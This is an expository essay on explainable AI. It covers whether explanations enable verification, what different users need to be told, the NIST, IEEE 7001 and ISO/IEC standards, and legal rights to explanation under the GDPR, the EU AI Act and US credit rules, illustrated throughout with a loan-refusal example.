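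Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published studies. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the combination outperformed both. In the other three, the combination succeeded although the explanations did not allow verification, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allow verification, after the results were published.

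Guo and colleagues reply that, besides helping people verify an answer, an explanation may help them decide when to rely on their own knowledge. For instance, a statement that the AI is often wrong does not verify any particular answer, but it may lead people to make better use of what they know.

A made-up case shows how an explanation could produce complementary performance. Suppose an AI reads X-rays and is right 90% of the time when it relies on the lungs, but only 50% when it relies on the background of the image. Each happens in half of all cases, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A doctor working alone is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case. A heatmap shows the doctor where the AI looked, though it doesn't let the doctor verify the diagnosis. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer when it used the lungs and otherwise relies on their own diagnosis, they will be right (90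 + 75) / 2 = 82.5% of the time, which is better than either alone.

Fok and Weld could call this partial verification, since they describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation may expose an obvious mismatch between how a system works and how it should work. But the more broadly they define verification, the harder it is to find a result that would contradict their theory.

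The evidence does not yet settle the dispute. The heatmaps in the deception experiment improved decisions without allowing verification, but they are not a counterexample, because people with heatmaps were still less accurate (72.5%) than the AI alone (87%). Guo and colleagues have shown that unverifiable explanations could lead to complementary performance. To make their case, they would need an experiment in which such explanations led to complementary performance and improved decisions more than a plain statement of the AI's confidence did.

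Users may not check an AI's advice even when they can. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked having explanations but accepted about as many recommendations with them as without. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The paper suggests that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. A verifiable explanation avoids this problem only if reading it is also how users check the answer, as in the maze.

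### When there is no agreed utility

The value of an explanation depends on the utilities, which people may disagree about. Guo and colleagues have published two sets for the biopsy. In the other set, a biopsy scores 0 for a patient with the disease and −100 for a patient without it, and not doing one scores −10 for any patient. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the risk of disease exceeds 90%. The signal that sorts patients into groups with risks of 70% and 10% would never lead to a biopsy, so its value falls from 0.1 to zero.

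Both sets also give the same score for not doing a biopsy on a sick patient as for not doing one on a healthy patient. Guo and colleagues note that without a biopsy, nobody observes whether the patient is sick. But a missed disease still matters to the patient, and a doctor would probably want the utilities to reflect this.

To handle such disagreements, the researchers calculate a signal's value at every possible threshold, the level of risk at which a person would switch from one action to the other. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any utilities. For a single cautious figure, they take the lowest value at any threshold. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this figure is always zero because at a threshold of 0, for example, the doctor does a biopsy whatever the signal says. The figure is useful only if people can agree on a narrower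 range. With the first set of utilities, the signal is worth at least 0.05 if doctors accept any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6.

For other purposes, people disagree about what to reward. Guo and colleagues consider a developer who uses explanations to find out which concepts a model has learned. One could score the developer by the number of distinct concepts found or by how much the model improves as a result. They prefer to measure improvement because it is closer to a practical benefit, but a scientist who wants to understand the model might prefer to count concepts.

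Their example of a refused loan applicant has a similar problem. The applicant chooses new characteristics, and the utility depends only on how close the model's new prediction comes to the desired one, not on the effort involved. Waiting for old credit enquiries to lapse and becoming ten years younger would have the same utility if both led to approval.

Some people who want an explanation have no decision to make. An applicant who has given up on borrowing may still want to know why the lender refused, and may feel entitled to a true answer. The framework can value that answer only if someone first decides how much knowing the truth is worth.

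## What do different users need to be told?

Whether an explanation gives enough information depends on who is using it and why. An applicant who has been refused a loan and has given up on borrowing may only want the true reason, while one who plans to apply again needs to know what to change. An inspector looking for discrimination needs to know how the model treats thousands of other people. A refusal letter that is enough for one of them may be nearly useless to the others.

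Even one person's needs can change. The counterfactual letter is enough for an applicant who keeps their job, but not if they are about to take a lower-paid one, because the letter leaves out the income floor. Sending the model's full code wouldn't solve the problem either, because most applicants could not find the answer to their question in it.

### Explanations as answers to questions

Pragmatic accounts of explanation hold that how good an explanation is depends partly on who is asking and why. Achinstein's theory, described earlier, is one such account. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave another in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he argued that an explanation answers a why-question and that the question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind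 of reason would count as an answer.

"Why did you refuse me?" could therefore be several questions:

- Why refuse me instead of approving me? You have five recent enquiries and we accept at most three.
- Why me and not my neighbour, who earns less? Your neighbour has only two enquiries.
- Why now, when you approved me last year? You have made four enquiries since then.
- Why refuse me instead of offering a smaller loan? Our model can only approve or refuse.

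All four answers could be true, but none would satisfy someone who had asked one of the other questions. The relevance relation matters too, because a manager who asks the first question may want a business reason for the limit, such as a high default rate among people with many enquiries. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers.

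The philosophers Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson later applied similar ideas to AI in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022). They treat explaining as communication that helps an audience understand something, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that matter for the audience's purposes. The applicant should be able to work out which future applications would succeed, and the inspector whether two people who differ only in place of birth could get different decisions. This definition usefully makes disagreements about purposes explicit. Two people may agree on everything a medical model's explanations convey and still dispute whether the model is explainable, because they disagree about what a doctor or a patient should be able to infer.

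In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), Carlos Zednik says that people in different roles ask different questions about a system. People who operate or examine it, or are subject to its decisions, mostly ask what it does and why. Developers also ask how it works inside and where in the system a particular step happens, because they may have to change it. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Oliver Buchholz treats an explanation method as a means to an end, so whether it is suitable depends on what needs explaining, to whom and for what goal. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether counterfactuals are better than feature attributions without specifying all three. Buchholz's approach resembles Guo and colleagues' decision framework, but the goal need not be a decision.

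### Does fitting the audience mean persuading it?

A lender might choose a purpose that a falsehood serves well. If the goal is to reduce complaints, the false letter about job length may be the best explanation available. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a general form of this objection in 1987. They pointed out that van Fraassen placed no limits on the relevance relation, so almost any truth could count as explaining any other. Someone who accepted astrological influence as relevant could explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars and planets.

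Defenders of the pragmatic account can reply that, for an AI system, the relevance relation can be fixed in advance so that only factors that affected the output count as reasons for it. The audience's needs then determine which facts to include and how to word them, but not what is true. Defenders can also reply that the account requires someone to state the explanation's purpose, and few lenders would want to write down "fewer complaints". This second reply works only if people other than the lender help choose the purpose.

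Neither reply deals with true statements that mislead. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) interviewed designers of AI systems about how much to tell users. One imagined a malicious engineer who has three or four reasons for refusing a loan and gives the applicant the most offensive one. A lender could just as easily give the least embarrassing one. For the applicant with an income of 25,000 and five enquiries, "you have too many enquiries" is true, but it wrongly suggests that fewer enquiries would be enough to get the loan.

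An explanation fitted to its audience therefore has to lead readers to correct conclusions as well as be true. The definition of transparency that Schor and colleagues quote from the IEEE 7001 standard requires truthful information and warns against framing that is technically true but leads to misunderstanding.

### What users ask

Researchers can find out what people want to know by collecting their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a widely used list, the XAI Question Bank. They started from the available techniques and worked out which questions each could answer. They then added three kinds of question about the system as a whole, which made nine categories. For the lender's model, these might be:

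- How: how does the model decide in general?
- Why: why did it refuse this applicant?
- Why not: why didn't it approve them?
- What if: what would it decide if their income fell to 28,000?
- How to be that: what would have to change for it to approve them?
- How to still be this: what could change without affecting the decision?
- Input: what data did the developers train it on?
- Output: what does its output mean, and how should I use it?
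- Performance: how often is it wrong?

The researchers discussed the list with 20 people, mostly designers, who worked on AI products at IBM, and asked what users of those products wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product. The remaining 24 led the researchers to add new kinds of question, such as how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other users.

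"Why" and "why not" questions often ranked at the top and came up for every product, usually after a surprising output. Existing techniques tended to answer "why" but not "why not". One interviewee described a tool that predicted a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but left open whether a skinny cut would have sold. This is an example of van Fraassen's contrast class, and the software often has no record of which alternative the user expected.

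Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI. Interviewees doubted that an accuracy figure would help these users, and thought people wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular use and what kind of mistakes it made. In medical imaging, for example, doctors would rather have many false alarms than miss a tumour.

"What if" and "how to be that" questions were rare, with only three examples, although they are the ones a refused applicant most needs to ask. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may ask for such explanations more often once they know these are possible. How often people ask for an explanation is therefore an imperfect guide to how much they need it.

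The interviews also suggest how needs differ between groups. Users with a background in AI or data analysis and people responsible for quality control were more likely to ask how a model works in general. One designer could not imagine busy doctors stopping to read about an AI system, though they would probably want some confirmation of how it made decisions. Another said doctors disliked explanations of the system's reasoning and responded better to the published evidence for a treatment, laid out as a doctor would look for it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people making decisions need something they can check. A developer looking for a fault, however, would need the kind of explanation these doctors disliked.

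This evidence is all second-hand, because the researchers interviewed designers at one company about what users want. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the question bank with people using an AI system and found several recurring needs that were missing from it. A literature review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), groups end users' needs under format, completeness, accuracy and currency (being up to date). It adds that researchers have a limited understanding of how these needs vary between fields such as medicine and finance. The original list is therefore incomplete, and research gives only a rough picture of how the needs of lay people, professionals and developers differ.

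A person's role can also change. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, cite interviews in which people took the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, a loan officer who notices a run of odd refusals may start to act as an inspector. Liao and colleagues list other influences on what people ask, including the stakes, the time available and whether they are new to the system. New users often ask about the system's data and output, and experienced ones ask why it has done something unexpected.

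### Roles, purposes and tests

A design team can use users' questions both to choose an explanation and to judge it. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) base the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation on the same user questions. They used this process to design explanations for a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

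The table below does something similar for five roles. The tests are suggestions based on the measures in earlier sections.

| Role | Purpose | Typical questions | Test of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Correct an error or succeed next time | Why was I refused? What would have to change? | Can they spot a wrong entry in their data and pick out which future applications would succeed? |
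| Loan officer | Answer applicants and refer doubtful cases | Why this applicant and not a similar one? When is the model likely to be wrong? | Do they pass on the reason correctly and catch more of the model's errors than colleagues without explanations? |
| Doctor | Decide whether to accept a diagnosis | What evidence supports it? What mistakes does the system make? | Are their diagnoses better than with the bare prediction, including when the prediction is wrong? |
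| Developer | Find and fix faults | How does the model work? What did it learn from? | Can they find a fault that a colleague has planted, and does their repair work? |
| Inspector | Decide whether the system meets a rule | Which inputs does it use? How does it treat different groups? | Do they reach the right verdict on test systems whose faults the testers know? |

The counterfactual letter about three enquiries would pass part of the applicant's test but fail the inspector's, while a list of the model's inputs might pass part of the inspector's test but fail the applicant's.

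Someone has to decide what score on a test is good enough. If 70% of applicants can pick out the applications that would succeed, that decision should depend on what happens to the other 30%. The right comparison also differs between users. For a doctor, it is how well they do without the explanation, while for an applicant it may be whether they know enough to avoid a serious mistake.

### The four NIST principles

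Standards bodies have tried to turn these ideas into requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft set of principles in 2020, which NIST presented as a way to start a conversation about what people should expect of automated decisions. The final version, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, has these four:

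- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

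The first principle requires only that the system give some reason. The lender's circular letter in set notation satisfies the first and third principles but fails the second, because it is not meaningful to most applicants. The false letter about job length is easy to understand but fails the third. The fourth would require a model built for salaried employees to identify self-employed applicants as people it should not assess.

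The second of these principles requires an explanation to fit its audience, and the third requires it to be true of the system. Keeping these requirements separate is necessary to meet the persuasion objection. An explanation must satisfy both, so a false one fails even if users like it. But the principles set no thresholds, so an assessor still has to decide how many readers must understand an explanation and how much of the system's reasoning it may leave out.

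### The IEEE ladder, applied to the lender

IEEE (2022), an international engineering association, says its standard 7001 sets measurable, testable levels of transparency. The standard covers autonomous systems, broadly defined to include robots, chatbots and software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Winfield, Booth and colleagues who worked on the draft, describes separate scales from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, so a system can score high for one group and low for another.

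One of the standard's examples treats loan applicants as users of a credit-scoring system, although they don't operate it, and recommends levels 1 to 3 for them. The table gives the levels for users as Schor and colleagues quote them from a late draft of the standard. They found that the draft matched the published version in the relevant parts. The examples and checks in the table are illustrations.

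| Level | What the user gets | What the lender might provide | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | The word "refused" | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A web page saying that the model considers income and recent enquiries, with sample cases | That the page exists and covers these points |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice tool with invented applicants | That the tool works and gives the same decisions as the model |
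| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A "why?" button that replies that five enquiries exceed the limit of three | That it replies, and whether altering the stated reason alters the decision |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | An answer to "What if I had three enquiries and earned 28,000?" | That it replies, and whether the model decides that case as stated |
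| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An account page that says when old enquiries will lapse and warns that a new job pays too little | That it updates; whether it adapts well enough is a matter of judgement |

A document alone can meet Level 1. Level 2 needs working software, but an assessor could mark it as met without asking whether anyone learned from the software. Levels 3 and 4 are the most testable, because an assessor can ask the system questions and compare the answers with what the model does. Level 4 is easier to check than Level 3 because its answers amount to predictions, which the assessor can test by running the model.

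The standard's basic test is less demanding than this. Winfield and colleagues explain that an assessor only checks whether the required property is demonstrably present. A false answer would conflict with the standard's definition of transparency. But Winikoff and colleagues point out that the standard includes an example assessment of a medical diagnosis system that leaves out how anyone would know that an explanation gives the real reason. Their own scoresheet covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers have done to make them reliable. It also covers more kinds of question, such as "why not?" and "what would I need to change?".

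This omission matters more now than it did in 2021, when Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can easily answer "why?" and "what if?" questions. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a trip and then explain its recommendations. It handled a wide range of questions surprisingly well, but the researchers had no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons.

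A higher level also does not always give users more information. A level 1 web page that stated both of the lender's conditions would be more useful to many applicants than a level 3 button that mentioned only enquiries. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a lender could provide the button without the page. At level 4, applicants learn about the income floor only if they think to ask about income.

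Among the other groups, accident investigators have the levels of explanation that are easiest to test, because an assessor can run the system and see what it recorded. Each level adds to the one before. In the version for robots, they start with a recording of the surroundings, then add time-stamped logs of inputs and actions, and finally logs of the reasons for decisions and tools for viewing them. For lawyers and expert witnesses, the first four levels in a worked example consist mostly of paperwork: certified quality management, an assessment of ethical risks, a process of ethical governance and complete audit trails. These show how carefully a company works but may contain nothing about why it refused a particular applicant.

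Winfield and colleagues describe a draft under which a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so the lender could comply by publishing a suitable web page. They say the claim "system x is compliant" would be misleading on its own, and that a proper statement gives the level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks. In one of their examples, a hospital cleaning robot needs only levels 1 and 2 for its users, because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.

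### What designers made of the levels

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, developers and managers in late 2021 and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 in one of two scenarios from the standard. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven found it inappropriate. All 11 who discussed the credit-scoring scenario thought the level they saw was incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One said the most important thing was missing, which was what applicants could do to improve their chances.

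The criticism is partly unfair, because the standard recommends all three levels together and each interviewee saw only one. But adding the other two would not answer the last objection. None of the three levels requires the lender to say what would change the decision, and even at level 4, applicants have to guess which changes to ask about.

The survey also raises doubts about the order of the levels, which are supposed to become harder to achieve. Half of the respondents thought level 2 would be difficult to provide, compared with about a third for level 3, 39% for level 4 and 81% for level 5. Each level received only 31 or 32 answers, but the results support treating the levels as different kinds of information instead of steps on a single scale.

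### The ISO/IEC specification

The newest of the three documents is technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), from the two main international standards organisations. It gives guidance on choosing methods to suit the objectives of developers, users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", among others. Under the specification, a team has to establish the need for an explanation before choosing a method, and that need includes the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. This approach is close to Buchholz's means-end account.

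The specification leaves more room for persuasion than the NIST principles do. It defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in terms people can understand. A rationale here identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification only has to give sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not the system relied on them. If the lender's software refused someone because of their enquiries, a sound argument for refusing them on other grounds could still count as an explanation.

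ISO/IEC suggest, for example, that an explanation for a loan applicant can focus on inputs the applicant controls, and can put being easy to understand ahead of accurately reflecting the system's inner workings. Focusing on what people can change is sensible, and leaving out technical detail does no harm in itself. But if an applicant fails the conditions on both income and credit enquiries, a lender might reason that enquiries are easier to control and mention only those.

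The specification also defines behavioural accuracy, the match between the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect and the decisions the system actually makes. Measuring it would expose this mistake, because readers of the letter would expect the lender to approve this applicant with three enquiries and an income of 25,000, but the model would reject the application.

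## What must a person be told when an automated decision goes against them?

Standards like these are mostly voluntary, but people turned down by an automated system also have legal rights. EU law requires a company to explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. US law requires a lender to give its main reasons for refusing credit. A notice can meet both requirements and still mislead the applicant about what to do next.

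### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

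CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when no human takes part and the effects are legal or similarly significant. People can also contest many such decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told CK too little. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough. CK challenged them before Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was:

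- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court whether the law required all this.

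In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The judges reasoned mainly that the right exists to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. They also compared translations of the law, in which the word for "meaningful" suggests useful or relevant information in some languages and important information in others. They treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be useful, relevant and important as well as intelligible.

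They therefore held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. A complete explanation is still acceptable under the judgment if people can follow it. The lender in the earlier example could disclose its whole rule, because the rule fits into one short sentence.

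The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The judges added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the judges offered it as one possibility, and "how far" may require more than one example.

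The Vienna court had also worried that a company could give false information. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that CK could use her separate right of access to check her data, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. It did not give her a general right to the material she would need to test the explanation against the system. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it may be unable to check that it is faithful.

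Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal trade secrets, and the judges held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the expert's list of scores.

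### When somebody else calculates the score

CK's case involved two companies, one that calculated the score and one that refused the contract. In 2023 the same court had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on that score. Much of the later litigation has been about how people can prove that a company did so, because they rarely know how a bank used their score.

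German courts have disagreed about how to show that a Schufa credit score played a decisive role in a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a Bamberg judgment of March 2025 that inferred this role from the score's commercial use and from letters that banks had sent. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) records a stricter approach, which a Munich appeal court took in July 2025. The court required a claimant who wanted the scoring stopped to set out a decision that rested substantially on the score.

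On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back for a new hearing. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that people can ask for details of the calculation if a company's decision depended substantially on the score. Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but that the ruling makes it easier for consumers to prove their case. According to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof. They also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and expected it to explain how it weighs each type of data.

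The ruling received little attention, partly because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), thinks that overlooking the ruling is a mistake and that it sets a dangerous course. If the right depends on a company's decision, people may have to wait for a refusal before they can find out how an agency scores them.

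Austrian authorities have applied the judgment more directly. Within two weeks, the country's data protection authority wrote to the financial services trade association about requests concerning credit scores (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in August 2025 an Austrian federal court ordered the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedures it had actually used. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which an agency denied making automated decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if other companies substantially rely on the score.

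The lender in the earlier example calculates its own result and acts on it. If no employee takes part in the decision, its applicants avoid this dispute about who relied on whom.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right for cases in which a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

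- a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the system is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and refuses the application, the GDPR right may not apply because a human made the decision, but Article 86 could.

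The Article 86 right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, which Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU or national law can make further exceptions. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

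"Main elements of the decision" is vague. A lender could argue that it covers the loan officer's reasons but not the model's rule. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a broader view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the court's interpretation of "meaningful" in CK's case should apply here too, and that an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC wants official guidelines to require deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to reply promptly with reasons if they refuse. These are proposals from a campaigning organisation, but its argument about what explanations are for is sensible, because a right to complain is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong.

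It is also unclear when the right starts. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a law that postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems on the main list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* leaves Article 86 with the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the right appears to exist already. But the law also postponed the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators would have postponed it if they had wanted to.

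Under another amendment, which may matter more in practice, the Act will apply to companies using high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this lets a lender avoid Article 86 indefinitely if it introduces its model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

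### The US rule for refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants they refuse, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. Lenders must give the main reasons and state them specifically. The regulation expressly rejects statements that an applicant failed to meet internal standards or did not reach the required score.

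An official comment on the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The comment cites no evidence for that number. Other comments matter more to what applicants learn:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
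- It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. The first, from 2022, states that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. If it relies on a method that approximates the model after a decision, it must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

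The second circular, from 2023, concerns the regulation's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. A lender may not tick the closest item if it does not reflect the real reason. For instance, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy, "purchasing history" is probably too general an explanation.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, so lenders and applicants should check the status of a circular before relying on it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, the regulation and the official comments, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

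### Three notices for the refused applicant

In the earlier example, the applicant earns 34,000 and has five recent enquiries, while the lender requires an income of at least 30,000 and accepts at most three recent enquiries. Suppose that no employee takes part in the decision and that each notice below also contains the standard legal details, such as the lender's address.

| Notice | US rule | GDPR |
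|---|---|---|
| **Vague:** "Your application did not reach the standard required by our automated assessment." | Fails. The regulation names this kind of statement as insufficient. | Fails. It does not identify the data or explain how the lender used them. |
| **One reason:** "Principal reason for refusal: number of recent credit enquiries." | Passes. The factor is specific, accurate and the only one that counted against the applicant. | Probably fails. It does not mention that the model also used income, or how it used either factor. |
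| **What would change the result:** "Our system used your income (34,000) and your recent credit enquiries (five). It refused you because of the enquiries. With three enquiries and the same income, it would have approved you." | Passes. It gives the same reason, with more detail than the rule requires. | Probably passes. It identifies the data and shows how a change would have altered the result. |

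The GDPR verdicts are predictions, because the judgment leaves the details to national courts. A strict court might reject even the longest notice, because the company has to explain the principles it actually applied, and the lender's model applied a minimum income to this applicant, who met it.

If a loan officer had made the decision, Article 86 would also require an explanation of the model's role. The longest notice would then need another sentence, such as "A member of staff made the decision after reading the system's recommendation".

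### How a lawful notice can mislead

Like the earlier counterfactual letter, the longest notice leaves out the minimum income. The words "and the same income" are accurate, but few people would take them as a warning that a lower income could lead to refusal. The US rule does not require the lender to mention the minimum, because income was not a reason for this refusal. Adding "You would also need an income of at least 30,000" would solve the problem.

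The one-reason notice is easier to misunderstand. It does not give the limit on enquiries or even state whether the applicant has too many or too few. Someone new to borrowing might apply to several other lenders to build up a record, and each application would add an enquiry. The notice is lawful because the official comments allow a lender to name a factor without explaining its effect.

These problems arise because both rules mainly concern a past decision, while many applicants want to know about the next one. The US rule protects applicants better when several factors counted against them. The second applicant in the earlier example, with an income of 25,000 and five enquiries, fails both conditions. If both failures count as principal reasons, the lender cannot mention only the enquiries.

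Nor does either kind of notice reveal whether the limit on enquiries excludes one group of people more often than another.

### The case for counterfactuals

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the best-known case for counterfactuals as a legal standard in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change to get a better result. They argued that a counterfactual can do all three without anyone having to understand how the model works internally. It also reveals little about the model, which makes it easier to reconcile with trade secrets.

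Their method searches for an altered case x′ that is close to the real case x but gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case and d is the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired one. Increasing λ makes this penalty stronger, until the output is close enough. For d, they suggest adding up the changes to each input k after dividing each by a measure of how much people vary:

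d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values and the median. Dividing each change by it lets the method compare a change in income with a change in the number of enquiries.

Counterfactuals can also expose objectionable rules. When Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the model depended on race.

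The 2025 judgment gives some support to their proposal, since the judges accepted that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. But the judges' main concern was to enable people to contest decisions, and a counterfactual only partly helps them do so. Our applicant can check whether they really made five enquiries, but to argue that the limit of three is unreasonable, they would also need the lender's grounds for choosing it, which the counterfactual doesn't include.

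### What counterfactuals take for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, 2020) treats counterfactuals and US-style reasons together, because both highlight a few features and leave out the rest. Whoever writes the explanation must choose which features to highlight, and the choice depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

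One assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Our applicant cannot delete two enquiries, only wait for them to lapse. Raising their income might mean changing jobs, which would shorten their time in their current job, another factor many lenders consider.

Another is that the data alone can show which changes are small. Suppose a different lender takes an applicant's income in thousands, subtracts five for each enquiry and approves anyone who scores at least 18. Our applicant, with an income of 34,000 and five enquiries, scores 34 − 25 = 9. The applicant would be approved with an income of 43,000, with only three enquiries, or with four enquiries and an income of 38,000. The table gives the distance of each option for two groups of customers, using the distance formula above.

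| Change | MAD: 10,000 for income, 1 for enquiries | MAD: 3,000 for income, 2 for enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 9,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Enquiries fall by two | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Income rises by 4,000 and enquiries fall by one | 1.4 | 1.8 |

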